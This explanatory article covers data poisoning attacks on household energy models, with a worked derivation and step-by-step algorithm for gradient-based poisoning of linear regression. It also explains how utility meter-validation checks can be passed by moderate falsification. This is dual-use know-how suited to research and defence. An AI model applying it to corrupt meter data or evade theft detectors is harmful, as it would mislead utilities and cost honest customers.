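# Data poisoning attacks on household energy consumption models, and defences against them

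## How household energy models are built and where their data come from

A household energy model is a computer program that learns from records of past electricity use to estimate things that nobody has measured directly, such as how much power a home's appliances will draw, which of them are running, or whether the customer is paying for all the power supplied. Utilities use these models to plan the grid and protect their revenue, and home automation systems use them to manage heating and storage. The models learn patterns of normal use from recorded readings. In a data poisoning attack, someone corrupts those readings before training, which can make the model's estimates wrong.

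Meter readings are now plentiful. Advanced meters made up 77.3% of American residential meters in 2023, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the US energy regulator, FERC. The report defines an advanced meter as one that records consumption at least hourly and delivers the data at least daily. In Great Britain, smart and advanced meters made up 72% of all gas and electricity meters in homes and small businesses at the end of June 2026, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the energy ministry, DESNZ.

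### From the meter to the model

Suppose a meter records that a home used 0.31 kilowatt-hours between 18:00 and 18:15. The meter is the first place where someone can falsify this reading, either by tampering with the device or by routing power around it.

Meters then send their readings to the utility over a communications network. At Oncor, a Texas network company, meters take readings every 15 minutes and transmit them every four hours, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Leveraging AMI Networks and Data* (2019), a guide that draws on more than 120 utility professionals. (AMI, or advanced metering infrastructure, comprises the meters, the network and the data systems.) Where meters form a radio mesh, the data pass through a gateway or data concentrator. India's Central Electricity Authority, CEA (2025), notes that the extra communication layers between meter and gateway currently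 differ from vendor to vendor. An attacker who breaks into the network between the meter and the utility, and gets past any encryption, can alter a reading without touching the meter.

The utility receives the reading at its head-end system, the server that communicates with the meters. According to the security firm Compass Security, this server sits in a buffer zone of the utility's network because it has to offer services to the outside. The reading then moves to the meter data management system, a database that checks readings, stores them and supplies them to billing and other programs.

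The checking is more mechanical than one might expect. CPUC's *Validating Editing and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data* (1998), a set of rules for the California market, is old but gives its thresholds exactly:

- The sum check compares the total of the interval readings with the change on the meter's running counter.
- The spike check takes the highest and third-highest readings of the day, and fails the highest if it exceeds the third by more than 180%.
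- The high/low check fails a month whose average daily use differs by more than 50% from the same month a year earlier.

A home that averaged 20 kWh a day last June passes the high/low check this June with any daily average from 10 to 30 kWh. The rules are mainly meant to catch faults such as a wrong meter constant or a transmission error, although the high/low check is also meant to catch energy diversion (theft). None of the three checks is likely to catch someone who falsifies readings but keeps the changes moderate and the totals consistent.

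Utilities replace failed or missing readings. Under the CPUC rules, software fills a gap of up to two hours by drawing a straight line between the valid readings on either side, and fills a longer gap with an average of comparable days. In one commercial system, users can also create measurements by hand, and the system keeps the data from before and after validation, which leaves a record of changes (Oracle, *About VEE*). In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice (2026) found that 36% of people with smart meters regularly have to submit manual readings to their supplier. So even without an attack, some readings in a utility's database did not come from a meter over the network.

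Models often learn from a copy of that database. A large query can bring the main system down, so some utilities copy the data into a separate store for analysis, according to the U.S. Department of Energy guide. Oncor's store holds two years of data, and its engineers develop algorithms on a further replica. For an attacker, changing only the copy has an advantage over changing the original, because every bill stays correct and no customer will complain. The copy is also a natural place for analysts to attach labels, such as "honest" or "theft", and a wrong label can mislead a model just as a wrong reading can. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review of attacks on power-system models, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) list three points of attack that fit this process: the sampling of the data, the labelling, and the server that holds the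 training set.

The last step is training, which is repeated as the model is updated. Oncor used to update its distribution planning forecasts yearly, but with smart-meter data it now updates them monthly. Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, argue that energy models need regular updates because new data arrive continuously, and that this makes attacks easier to mount. Each update is another opportunity for false data to enter the model. Jon Pettit, who manages Oncor's metering programme, advises in the government guide: "Trust the data. The meter doesn't lie." This is sensible advice for the field crews he had in mind, who cannot find a fault that the data point to, but it assumes that nobody has altered the data since the meter recorded them.

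Data take a shorter path inside a smart home. Billah and colleagues study a design in which appliance data go over a wireless network straight to a central server that trains the model. They identify the wireless link and the training set on the server as two points where an attacker could tamper with the data.

### Four uses

Appliance energy models predict the electricity that a home's appliances use over a short interval, based on conditions in and around the house. The standard example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Appliances Energy Prediction* (2017), a public dataset for predicting appliances' energy use in watt-hours for each ten minutes. The inputs include the temperature and humidity of individual rooms, the energy used by the lights, and the weather at the nearest airport. They also include two columns of random numbers, to test whether a model learns to ignore irrelevant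 inputs. Candanedo, Feldheim and Deramaix (2017), in *Data driven prediction models of energy use of appliances*, the study behind the data, found that the weather data improved the predictions. Those data came from a public website rather than the house's own sensors. A building's energy management system can use the predictions to decide, for instance, when to charge or discharge a battery.

Load forecasting models predict how much electricity a home, a transformer or a whole district will use over the coming hours, days or years. They use past consumption, usually with weather and calendar data. Grid operators consult short-term forecasts before they switch circuits, and planners use long-term ones to decide where to install bigger equipment. Household data have made these forecasts much more detailed. The Californian utility PG&E once represented five million customers with about 30 typical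 daily load curves, and according to the U.S. Department of Energy guide it now has some 320,000. Many forecasters use recurrent neural networks, which process a series step by step and carry forward a summary of what came before.

Load disaggregation, which the research literature calls non-intrusive load monitoring, splits a household total into its appliances without a sensor on each one. Liu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in Smart Grids*, write the total at time $t$ as

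$$x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,t}\, y_{i,t} + \epsilon_t$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the power of appliance $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if that appliance is on and 0 if it is off, and $\epsilon_t$ covers measurement noise and anything not on the list. If the meter shows 2,150 watts, the model might assign 2,000 to a kettle and 100 to a refrigerator, and leave 50 unexplained. Its output is either the power of each appliance or just the on/off states. Householders can use it to find what is costing them money, and utilities can use it to see which loads could move away from peak hours.

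A theft detector classifies a customer's readings over some period as genuine or falsified, often by computing a suspicion score. The utility's revenue protection staff then decide whom to investigate. Theft detection is the only one of the four uses in which the person supplying the data may have a direct financial reason to corrupt them. It also needs different measures of error from appliance prediction and load forecasting, because it outputs a category rather than a quantity.

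### Fitting a linear regression

The simplest of these models, and the kind that Billah and colleagues attack, is linear regression. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted energy use, the $x$'s are inputs such as kitchen temperature, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. Training means choosing the weights and the constant. The usual method, ordinary least squares (OLS), looks at the residuals, the differences between the recorded values and the predicted ones, and picks the weights that make the average squared residual as small as possible:

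$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\hat{y}_i\right)^2$$

Squaring the residuals gives large ones a lot of influence, since a residual of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a residual of 1. The simplest model has no inputs and predicts the same number every time, and least squares sets that number to the mean. With five readings of 100 Wh, the model predicts 100 Wh, but changing one reading to 600 Wh raises the prediction to 200 Wh, twice the value of each of the other four readings.

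OLS has a further weakness when inputs move together, as the temperatures of neighbouring rooms do. Suppose two thermometers always agree and the best fit requires their weights to add up to 4. Weights of 2 and 2, 4 and 0, or 10 and −6 all fit equally well, so OLS has no unique solution. Real thermometers almost agree, and small changes in the data can then change the weights a lot.

Ridge regression and LASSO address this by adding a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. Ridge adds $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ and LASSO adds $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, where the analyst chooses $\lambda$ to set the strength of the penalty. In the thermometer example, the ridge penalty is 8λ for the pair (2, 2), 16λ for (4, 0) and 136λ for (10, −6), so ridge spreads the weight evenly. The LASSO penalty is 4λ for either of the first two pairs and 16λ for the third, so LASSO rules out the extreme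 pair but can still put all the weight on one thermometer. Ridge pushes a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it rarely removes a weak input completely, whereas LASSO pushes equally strongly at any size and sets many weights to exactly zero.

Neural networks train on the same principle, but with far more parameters and a more flexible formula. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training data.

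### Measuring how wrong a model is

Four measures recur in this literature, two for quantities and two for theft detectors.

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Misses of 20 Wh and 40 Wh give (400 + 1,600) / 2 = 1,000 Wh².
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average miss as a percentage of the true value. Forecasts of 440 and 475 kWh, when the true loads are 400 and 500, miss by 10% and 5%, so the MAPE is 7.5%.
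- The detection rate is the share of falsifying customers whom the detector flags. If it flags 40 out of 50, the rate is 80%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of honest customers whom it flags. If it flags 19 out of 950, the rate is 2%.

Each of these measures can be misleading. MSE depends on the units, and researchers often rescale their data to run from 0 to 1 before training. On that scale, even an MSE of 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, a fifth of the whole range. MAPE becomes very large when the true value is small. If a home uses 10 Wh in a quiet interval and the forecast was 30 Wh, the error is 200%, so MAPE suits a district better than a single house. A low false alarm rate can still mean that many of the flagged customers are honest. In the example above, the rate is 2%, but 19 of the 59 customers flagged, nearly a third, are honest.

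### Three public datasets

Few researchers have access to a utility's own records, so most experiments use public data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dataset described earlier covers one low-energy house for about four and a half months, in 19,735 ten-minute records, so results based on it describe only that house.

The Irish smart-meter trial is much broader, covering over 5,000 homes and businesses in 2009 and 2010 (Commission for Energy Regulation, *CER Smart Metering Project*, 2012). Its readings are half-hourly (Big Data Access Working Group, *Smart Meter Electricity Trial Data*, 2019), but they show only each building's total electricity use.

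Pecan Street, a non-profit organisation in Texas, measures the electricity use of individual circuits in homes. Its publication *The Highest Resolution Energy Data on the Planet* (2026) describes equipment in more than 1,000 homes across ten US states and Puerto Rico, with up to 24 circuits per home and readings as often as every second. This detail makes the data useful for disaggregation, because researchers can run a model on the whole-home total and compare its estimates with each circuit's measured use. University researchers can get a free sample of up to 75 homes, according to Merski, an analyst at the organisation.

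## What counts as poisoning, and what the attacker knows and can change

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model trains on so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A false reading is not poisoning if the model does not train on it, or if nobody planted it to change the model, even if it does as much harm.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training, which it calls poisoning, from attacks on a model already in use. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, for instance, many homes train a shared model by sending updates, rather than their readings, to a server, and an attacker can send corrupt updates. An evasion attack changes only the input to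 a trained model.

Suppose a utility is about to train a load forecaster on two years of readings. If an attacker changes last March's readings before training, the model's weights will be different, and its forecasts can be wrong until the utility retrains it on clean data. If the attacker instead changes tonight's temperature data after training, tonight's forecast will be wrong, but the error ends when the false data stop.

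In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), Kortmann and Cramer note that energy researchers often use "false data injection" interchangeably with "adversarial attack", although the term comes from work on state estimation, which calculates a grid's condition from imperfect measurements. It is clearer to keep the terms apart, because false data injection describes what happens to a reading, while poisoning and evasion describe what happens to a model. An attacker can use a false reading for poisoning or evasion, and can also poison a model without one, by changing a customer's label from "theft" to "honest".

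Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-grid models, use one formula for both poisoning and evasion:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In an evasion attack, the attacker picks a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible, given the true output $y$ and fixed model parameters $\theta$. In poisoning, $\theta$ depends on $\delta$ because the model trains on the altered data. The attacker has to predict the result of that training when choosing $\delta$, which makes this a bilevel optimisation problem.

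### Four borderline cases

A thief might under-report consumption for a year without being caught. If the utility labels the readings as honest and trains its theft detector on them, the detector learns that such low readings are normal. This is theft and false data injection but not poisoning, because the thief wanted a smaller bill and was not trying to influence the detector. NIST's wording is looser, since it requires only that an adversary control part of the training data.

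The same readings would be poisoning if the thief had sent them to change the detector. NIST describes a similar attack on industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation. While they collect this data, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector misses the real attack later. The same readings produce the same detector whatever the motive, so defences have to handle both poisoning and ordinary theft, but ordinary theft is not evidence of how often poisoning happens.

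A faulty meter that sticks at zero also corrupts the training data, but this isn't poisoning because no attacker is involved, and NIST leaves such non-adversarial failures out of its taxonomy. The distinction matters when testing defences, because a method that copes well with random faults may still fail against an attacker, who can look for which readings to change, and to what values, to do the most damage.

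Supplying false weather data to a model when it makes a forecast is evasion. Forecasting programs often fetch temperatures from an outside service, and Agah and colleagues describe work by Chen, Tan and Zhang in which an error of even one degree could make a load forecast much too high or too low. If the utility archives the false temperatures and retrains the model on them, the attack is also poisoning. Agah and colleagues describe a poisoning study by Liang and colleagues, who altered temperature and load data in a forecaster's training set.

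The last case is a customer who disguises readings for privacy. Xiao, Alduaij and Weng (2026) point out in *A Unified Privacy-Preserving Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* that household load data can reveal when people are at home, which appliances they use and their socio-economic status. In *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose adding small changes to the readings that mislead a load disaggregation model but sum to zero over each window of time. For example, readings of 300, 500 and 400 Wh might become 340, 440 and 420 Wh. The total is still 1,200 Wh, so the bill is correct and the readings pass the sum check.

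Disguising meter readings to mislead a disaggregation model is evasion, because the model already exists. But if the utility stores the disguised readings and later trains a load forecaster on them, the forecaster learns a false daily pattern, even though nobody intended this. A disaggregation model is less exposed to this side effect because training it usually requires separate measurements of each appliance, which an ordinary customer's meter does not supply.

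### Evasion attacks on disaggregation and forecasting

Research on attacking load disaggregation has concentrated on evasion. Bousbiat, Himeur and colleagues (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Deep Load Disaggregation to Adversarial Attacks*, used the fast gradient sign method, which changes each input by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

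For example, suppose a linear model predicts $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and its prediction is already slightly too high. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method raises $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, which adds 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to the prediction. The attacker needs to know the model's parameters to calculate whether to raise or lower each input.

Bousbiat and colleagues attacked two neural networks, Seq2Point and Seq2Seq, trained on four months of data from one British house. Seq2Point estimates an appliance's power at a single moment from a window of readings, while Seq2Seq estimates it for the whole window. They scored on/off detection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "on" calls that are right with the share of real "on" periods that the model detects. Averaged over a washing machine, kettle, microwave and fridge, Seq2Point's F1 fell from 0.75 without an attack to 0.53 at $\epsilon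 = 0.10$ and 0.37 at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Seq2Seq's F1 fell much less, from 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.66 at the same values of $\epsilon$.

F1 does not capture all of the damage. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, Seq2Seq's F1 for the washing machine was unchanged at 0.66, but its average error rose from 13 to 52 watts. The researchers counted the machine as "on" only above 500 watts, so smaller errors often did not change the on/off classification. They also give $\epsilon$ without a unit, so it is hard to tell how much the attack must change a real meter reading.

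An attacker does not always need to know the model's parameters. In *Stealthy Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Models* (2021), Wang and Srikantha query the target model, train a substitute on its answers, and design small input changes that fool the substitute and usually the target too. They cite Trickl, an app from the Canadian utility London Hydro. Its disaggregation feature, then in pre-production, accepted a query every minute, so 2,000 queries would take about 33 hours.

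In *A Robust and Privacy-Aware Federated Learning Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2024), Agarwal, Ardakanian and Pal consider homes that train a disaggregation model together, some of which deliberately mislabel their own data. They describe the work as the first, to their knowledge, to study and mitigate model poisoning on real disaggregation data from highly varied homes.

Attacks on forecasts do not always cause financial losses in proportion to the forecasting error. Kortmann and Cramer manipulated the inputs of a model that forecasts electricity prices for factories, which use the forecasts to shift production to cheaper hours. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of shifting. The factories were simulated and the result may not apply to homes, but it is a reason to measure the financial losses from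 an attack as well as the forecasting error.

### Aim, knowledge and access

An attacker can try to make a model inaccurate in general or to cause one chosen error. NIST calls the first an availability attack, because it can leave the model too inaccurate to use. These attacks are usually detectable, since standard measures of performance drop sharply. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for only a few samples, which makes it much harder to defend against. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern that the attacker planted during training.

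An attacker may want a theft or anomaly detector to miss falsified readings, as a thief would, or to raise more false alarms. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh draw this distinction in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2022). Agarwal and colleagues suggest a more commercial motive, in which someone linked to an appliance manufacturer makes a household's air conditioner look inefficient in order to sell a new one.

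White-box attackers know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. Black-box attackers lack the training data, the parameters or both, and work from substitute data or the model's outputs. Some attackers use no knowledge of the model and falsify whatever data they can reach. Papers define these categories differently. Agah and colleagues call an attack white-box if the intruder knows the original dataset, whereas Wang and Srikantha focus on knowledge of the model's parameters and architecture. NIST puts partial knowledge into a separate grey-box category. For example, a home attacking a federated system receives the shared model and so knows its parameters, but cannot see other homes' data. It is therefore a black-box attacker under the first definition above, but a grey-box attacker under NIST's.

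Access is a separate matter from knowledge. A customer might reach only the readings of one meter, while a dishonest analyst might be able to edit every label. The two kinds of access can overlap:

- In appliance energy prediction, the measured energy use is itself the label, the value that the model learns to predict. Changing it changes the label.
- In load forecasting, a reading is the label for its own hour and then an input for later hours.
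- In theft detection, the customer supplies the readings and the utility decides whether to label them honest. NIST calls an attack without control of the labels "clean-label" poisoning.

An attacker can also change intermediate values that the system calculates and stores. The detector that Bhattacharjee and colleagues attack calculates a daily figure for a whole neighbourhood and stores running totals of how far that figure strays outside its normal band. They call these totals residuals, though the word means something different in regression. An attacker who can edit the stored totals does not need to tamper with a meter, but must act after the system has collected most of the data and before it learns its alarm thresholds.

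The table places the main poisoning attacks by aim, knowledge and access.

| Attack | Described by | Aim | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised false points against linear regression | NIST | General inaccuracy | White-box, or a substitute model and data | Training set, including labels |
| Two-stage attack on appliance prediction | Billah and colleagues | General inaccuracy | For the optimised stage, the data and algorithm or substitutes for them | Readings in transit, then the training set |
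| Altered load and temperature histories | Agah and colleagues | Wrong forecasts | None for crude changes | Readings and weather records |
| Label flipping | NIST | General inaccuracy or a chosen error | None of the model | Labels |
| Falsified readings against a theft detector | Agah and colleagues | Missed theft | None for simple under-reporting | Readings |
| Random falsification at a share of meters | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Missed falsification | None of the model | Readings |
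| Changes to selected stored residuals | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Missed falsification | White-box | Stored intermediate values |
| Corrupt updates to a shared load forecaster | Agah and colleagues | Wrong forecasts | The shared model, but not other homes' data | Model updates |
| Label flipping in shared disaggregation | Agarwal and colleagues | One class of output wrong | The shared model, but not other homes' data | Own labels, and through them the updates |

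### Adding points or changing them

In the general literature, attacks on regression often add false points to a clean dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this is infeasible with smart meters. Every meter must be physically registered with the utility, so an outsider cannot invent one. The number of readings is also fixed, since a meter that reports hourly produces 24 a day. An attacker therefore has to alter existing readings.

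The argument is convincing for their own detector, which reduces the readings of 200 homes to a single ratio per day. Two years of training data therefore yield 730 ratios, and adding a meter would change these ratios but not their number.

The argument is weaker for appliance data. The UCI dataset already has a record for almost every ten-minute slot in the recording period, so almost any added row would need a duplicate timestamp or a date outside the period, and a simple check would expose it. But the basic regression does not need timestamps, and an analyst who deletes them before training can no longer run that check. Billah and colleagues assume an attacker who can inject data during training, and someone with that much access can add rows as well as change them.

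Pooled data are even more open to added records. If a theft detector treats each customer's week as one row, the number of rows depends on how many customers the analyst includes. Registration helps only if someone compares the customers in the training set with the utility's register. The same applies to federated learning, where Agarwal and colleagues assume that an attacker can control a group of colluding clients. A server that accepts updates only from registered meters would exclude invented homes but still admit real ones whose owners cooperate with the attacker.

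Registration also doesn't stop someone from opening a genuine account and then falsifying its readings. One new home alongside 200 honest ones would supply about 0.5% of the pooled rows. To reach 10%, the attacker would need 23 new homes, each with its own meter. This is possible in principle, but slower and more expensive than breaking into the database.

The claim holds when the calendar alone determines the number of training points. Otherwise, it depends on whether anyone checks the training set against the register and the clock.

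### Counting the poisoned share

The poisoning rate is the share of the final training set that the attacker controls. If $p$ false points join $n$ true ones, the rate is

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

Adding 10 false points to 100 true ones gives a poisoning rate of 10/110, or 9.1%, because the false points also increase the total. The attacker must add 12 false points to reach at least 10%, and 25 to reach 20%. If the attacker instead overwrites 10 of the 100 points, the total stays at 100 and the rate is exactly 10%.

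Overwriting also destroys true information. If the mean-only model is trained on 100 true readings of 100 Wh each, adding ten false readings of 600 Wh raises the prediction to about 145 Wh, while changing ten of the existing readings to 600 Wh raises it to 150 Wh.

The poisoning rate also depends on whether one counts readings or training rows. Suppose a forecasting model predicts each hourly reading from the previous 24. One false reading then appears in 25 training rows, once as the label and 24 times as an input. In a series of 1,000 hourly readings, ten widely spaced false ones make up 1% of the readings but affect about a quarter of the rows.

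In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the attacker falsified readings from 20% to 70% of the meters between April and June 2014, while the training data covered all of 2014 and 2015. An attack on half the meters therefore corrupts about 6% of the individual readings, but it affects about 12% of the daily ratios, because every ratio in those three months includes some false readings. A paper could report this attack's poisoning rate as 50%, 6% or 12%, so rates from different papers cannot be meaningfully compared without knowing what each paper counts.

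### How realistic the access is

Utilities already screen for meter tampering. Wang and Srikantha cite anomaly detection systems deployed in Europe and Asia, and explain that the usual thresholds catch the kind of spikes or large drops that theft and tampering produce. A customer who evades these checks with one meter still controls only a tiny share of the data for a model trained on thousands of homes.

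Reaching many meters or the central database requires an insider or a serious intrusion. Zhang and colleagues cite published failure scenarios for the power industry that include malware on smart meters and weak encryption on the network. Security specialists consider these scenarios possible, but the scenarios do not show how often such failures occur. The review also cites real intrusions. In Ukraine, attackers entered a utility's business network through a phishing email and then opened circuit breakers at substations. In 2021, a ransomware group stole operating data from a renewable energy company.

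These incidents show that outsiders can get deep into energy companies' systems, so it is reasonable to assume that a determined attacker could gain database access. But neither attacker falsified household readings to corrupt a model. There is even less evidence that attackers would have full knowledge of the target. Zhang and colleagues found that most studies of attacks on power-system models assume complete information about the power system and the model's inputs, and that very few limit what the attacker can do. Assuming full knowledge is useful for finding the worst case, but is little help in estimating what a typical intruder could achieve.

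The size of the training set matters as much as the difficulty of the break-in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' detector uses data from 200 homes, so an attacker would have to compromise 40 meters to reach even the lowest share they tested. A model of one home's appliances may get all its data over a single wireless network, and an attacker who controls that network could falsify any share of the data.

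## Poisoning as a bilevel optimisation problem

An attacker who can add only a few false points needs to know how the model will respond to each of them. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem for linear regression. They write the attacker's task as

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D',\theta_p^\star)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta_p^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\;\theta)$$

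Here $D_{tr}$ is the true training data, $D_p$ is the set of false points, and $\theta$ is the model's weights and constant. The inner level, on the right, is ordinary training, which picks the $\theta$ that minimises the loss $L$ on the true and false points together. In the outer level, on the left, the attacker picks the false points that maximise the trained model's error $W$ on a set of clean data, $D'$. The attacker may add at most $p$ points. Each point's features (the inputs) and response (the value the model learns to predict, such as an appliance's energy use) must stay within the range of the true data, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

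The outer level uses clean data because the attacker wants wrong predictions for real cases. If the false points counted towards the error, an attacker could raise it by adding points that the model predicts badly, without changing any predictions for real cases. In a targeted attack, the attacker measures the error only on the chosen cases. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the targeted version as a "min-min" problem because the attacker minimises the distance between the model's prediction and a chosen wrong answer, while training minimises the loss.

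Zhang and colleagues give the same two-level formula for power-system models. Billah and colleagues also call their attack on appliance models "bi-level", but they mean that it occurs at two stages, during communication and training.

### Why the attacker cannot solve one level at a time

A very small example shows the difficulty. Take a model with one weight and no constant, $y = wx$, and three true points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Least squares sets $w$ to the sum of the $xy$ products divided by the sum of the $x^2$ terms, which is 14/14 = 1, and the model fits perfectly. Now let an attacker add one point whose $x$ and $y$ can each be anything from 0 to 3. A false point $(x, 0)$ adds nothing to the first sum and $x^2$ to the second, so

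$$w=\frac{14}{14+x^2}$$

| False point | Weight after training | Mean squared error on the true points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.933 | 0.021 |
| (2, 0) | 0.778 | 0.230 |
| (3, 0) | 0.609 | 0.715 |

If the attacker ignores retraining and treats $w$ as fixed at 1, the error on the true points is zero whatever the false point is, so there is nothing to maximise. A more sensible shortcut is to add the point that the current model misses by most. Two points, (3,0) and (0,3), tie with an error of 3. Adding (3,0) lowers the weight to 0.609, but adding (0,3) has no effect, because at $x = 0$ the model predicts 0 whatever its weight. The attacker has to work out the refitted model to see which point does more damage.

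Choosing the weight and the false point together to maximise the error doesn't work either, because it would give an absurd weight such as −100, which no training run on these data would produce. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) makes the same point about bilevel problems in general. Bilevel problems are also NP-hard, even when the outer level is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with its size.

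### How the weights move with a false point

In the example, the attacker could try a grid of points and refit the model for each, but this soon becomes impractical with more features. With 25 features, there are $2^{25}$ corners, about 34 million, where a single false point could be placed, and the attacker must also choose its response. Jagielski and colleagues therefore use the gradient, the direction in which a small move of the false point raises the clean-data error fastest.

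The false point $x_c$ affects the error only through the trained parameters, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{x_c}W=\nabla_{x_c}\theta^{\top}\cdot\nabla_{\theta}W$$

The first factor is how much the parameters change when the false point moves and the model is retrained. Calculating it seems to require retraining for every small move. The second factor is how much the error changes when the parameters change, which is easy to calculate.

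There is a way round this when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as it is in linear regression. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, so the attacker can replace the whole inner problem with its optimality condition:

$$\nabla_{\theta}L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\theta)=0$$

The condition holds before the false point moves and must hold again after the model has adjusted. Its left-hand side therefore stays at zero, and so its derivative with respect to $x_c$ is zero as well. The false point enters the condition directly and also through $\theta$, which gives two terms:

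$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_{\theta}L+\nabla_{x_c}\theta^{\top}\cdot\nabla^2_{\theta}L=0$$

This is a system of linear equations in the unknown $\nabla_{x_c}\theta$, and its solution is

$$\nabla_{x_c}\theta^{\top}=-\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_{\theta}L\,\left(\nabla^2_{\theta}L\right)^{-1}$$

The first factor on the right measures how far the move shifts the gradient of the loss from zero at the old optimum. The Hessian, $\nabla^2_\theta L$, measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. When the loss curves sharply, a small change in the parameters is enough to bring the gradient back to zero.

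In the example, half the sum of squared errors is $\frac12[14(w-1)^2+(wx-y)^2]$ for a false point $(x,y)$. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$14(w-1)+x(wx-y)=0$$

Moving $x$ while holding $w$ fixed changes the left side at a rate of $2wx-y$, and moving $w$ changes it at a rate of $14+x^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{dw}{dx}=-\frac{2wx-y}{14+x^2}$$

At (1,0), where $w$ is 14/15, this comes to −0.124. Differentiating $14/(14+x^2)$ directly gives $-28x/(14+x^2)^2$, which has the same value. A numerical check agrees too, since raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 lowers $w$ from 0.93333 to 0.93208, a rate of about −0.125. (The closed form that Jagielski and colleagues print for squared loss comes out twice as large for ordinary least squares. This leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged, so the attack still works.)

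The error on the true points is $\frac{14}{3}(w-1)^2$, and at (1,0) it changes by −0.622 per unit of $w$. Multiplying this by −0.124, the change in $w$ per unit of $x$, gives +0.077, so increasing $x$ increases the error. At (3,0) the product is +0.580. The gradient still points outwards when $x$ reaches its limit, so the worst point lies at a corner of the allowed range.

### The attack, step by step

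The attack uses this gradient to climb towards a larger error, one false point at a time:

1. Fit the model to the true data and an initial set of false points.
2. Take one false point and calculate the gradient of the clean-data error.
3. Try steps of various lengths in that direction and keep the best. If a value leaves the allowed range, move it back to the limit.
4. Refit the model, then go to the next false point.
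5. After a full round, compare the error with that of the round before. Stop if it has hardly changed, and otherwise begin another round.

Refitting the model is the main computational burden of the attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) point out in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that the attacker has to retrain the model for every candidate point. This is tolerable for linear regression because it trains quickly.

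This kind of climb can stop at a poor local maximum. If the attacker in the example starts the false point at (1,2), above the true line, the point pulls the weight up instead of down. The climb then ends near (1.3, 3), where the error is only 0.093. Starting at (2,1), below the line, leads to (3,0) and an error of 0.715.

Jagielski and colleagues begin by copying true points at random and changing their responses. Inverse flipping replaces a response $y$ with $1-y$, while boundary flipping also rounds the result to 0 or 1. A response of 0.3 becomes 0.7 under inverse flipping and 1 under boundary flipping. They also tried many ways of choosing the starting features and were surprised to find that none was significantly better than a random choice.

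Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each false point's label fixed because a category can't change gradually. In regression the response is continuous, so Jagielski and colleagues adjust it along with the features. The same derivation covers changes to the response. In the example, the weight changes by $x/(14+x^2)$ for each unit change in $y$. An attacker who starts at (2,1) and can move only $x$ ends at (3,1) with an error of 0.318, less than half the error from moving both $x$ and $y$.

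Categorical features cause problems for any gradient method. Load models often use the day of the week, which analysts usually encode as seven columns of zeros and ones, and a gradient step might set the Tuesday column to 0.4, which doesn't represent any day. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats such columns as yes-or-no decisions inside the bilevel problem. This makes the problem much harder, and the paper's main practical method is a heuristic, which finds good attacks but doesn't guarantee the best one.

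The most damaging point isn't always at a corner. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies regressions that predict a key's position in a sorted database. The attacker adds a key but cannot choose its response, because the response is the key's rank, and each new key shifts the ranks of all larger keys. The paper proves that the most damaging single key is always right next to a real one. It also shows that adding the most damaging key and then the next most damaging can miss the most damaging combination. In its example, this procedure picks keys 12 and 10, but the most damaging pair is 37 and 38.

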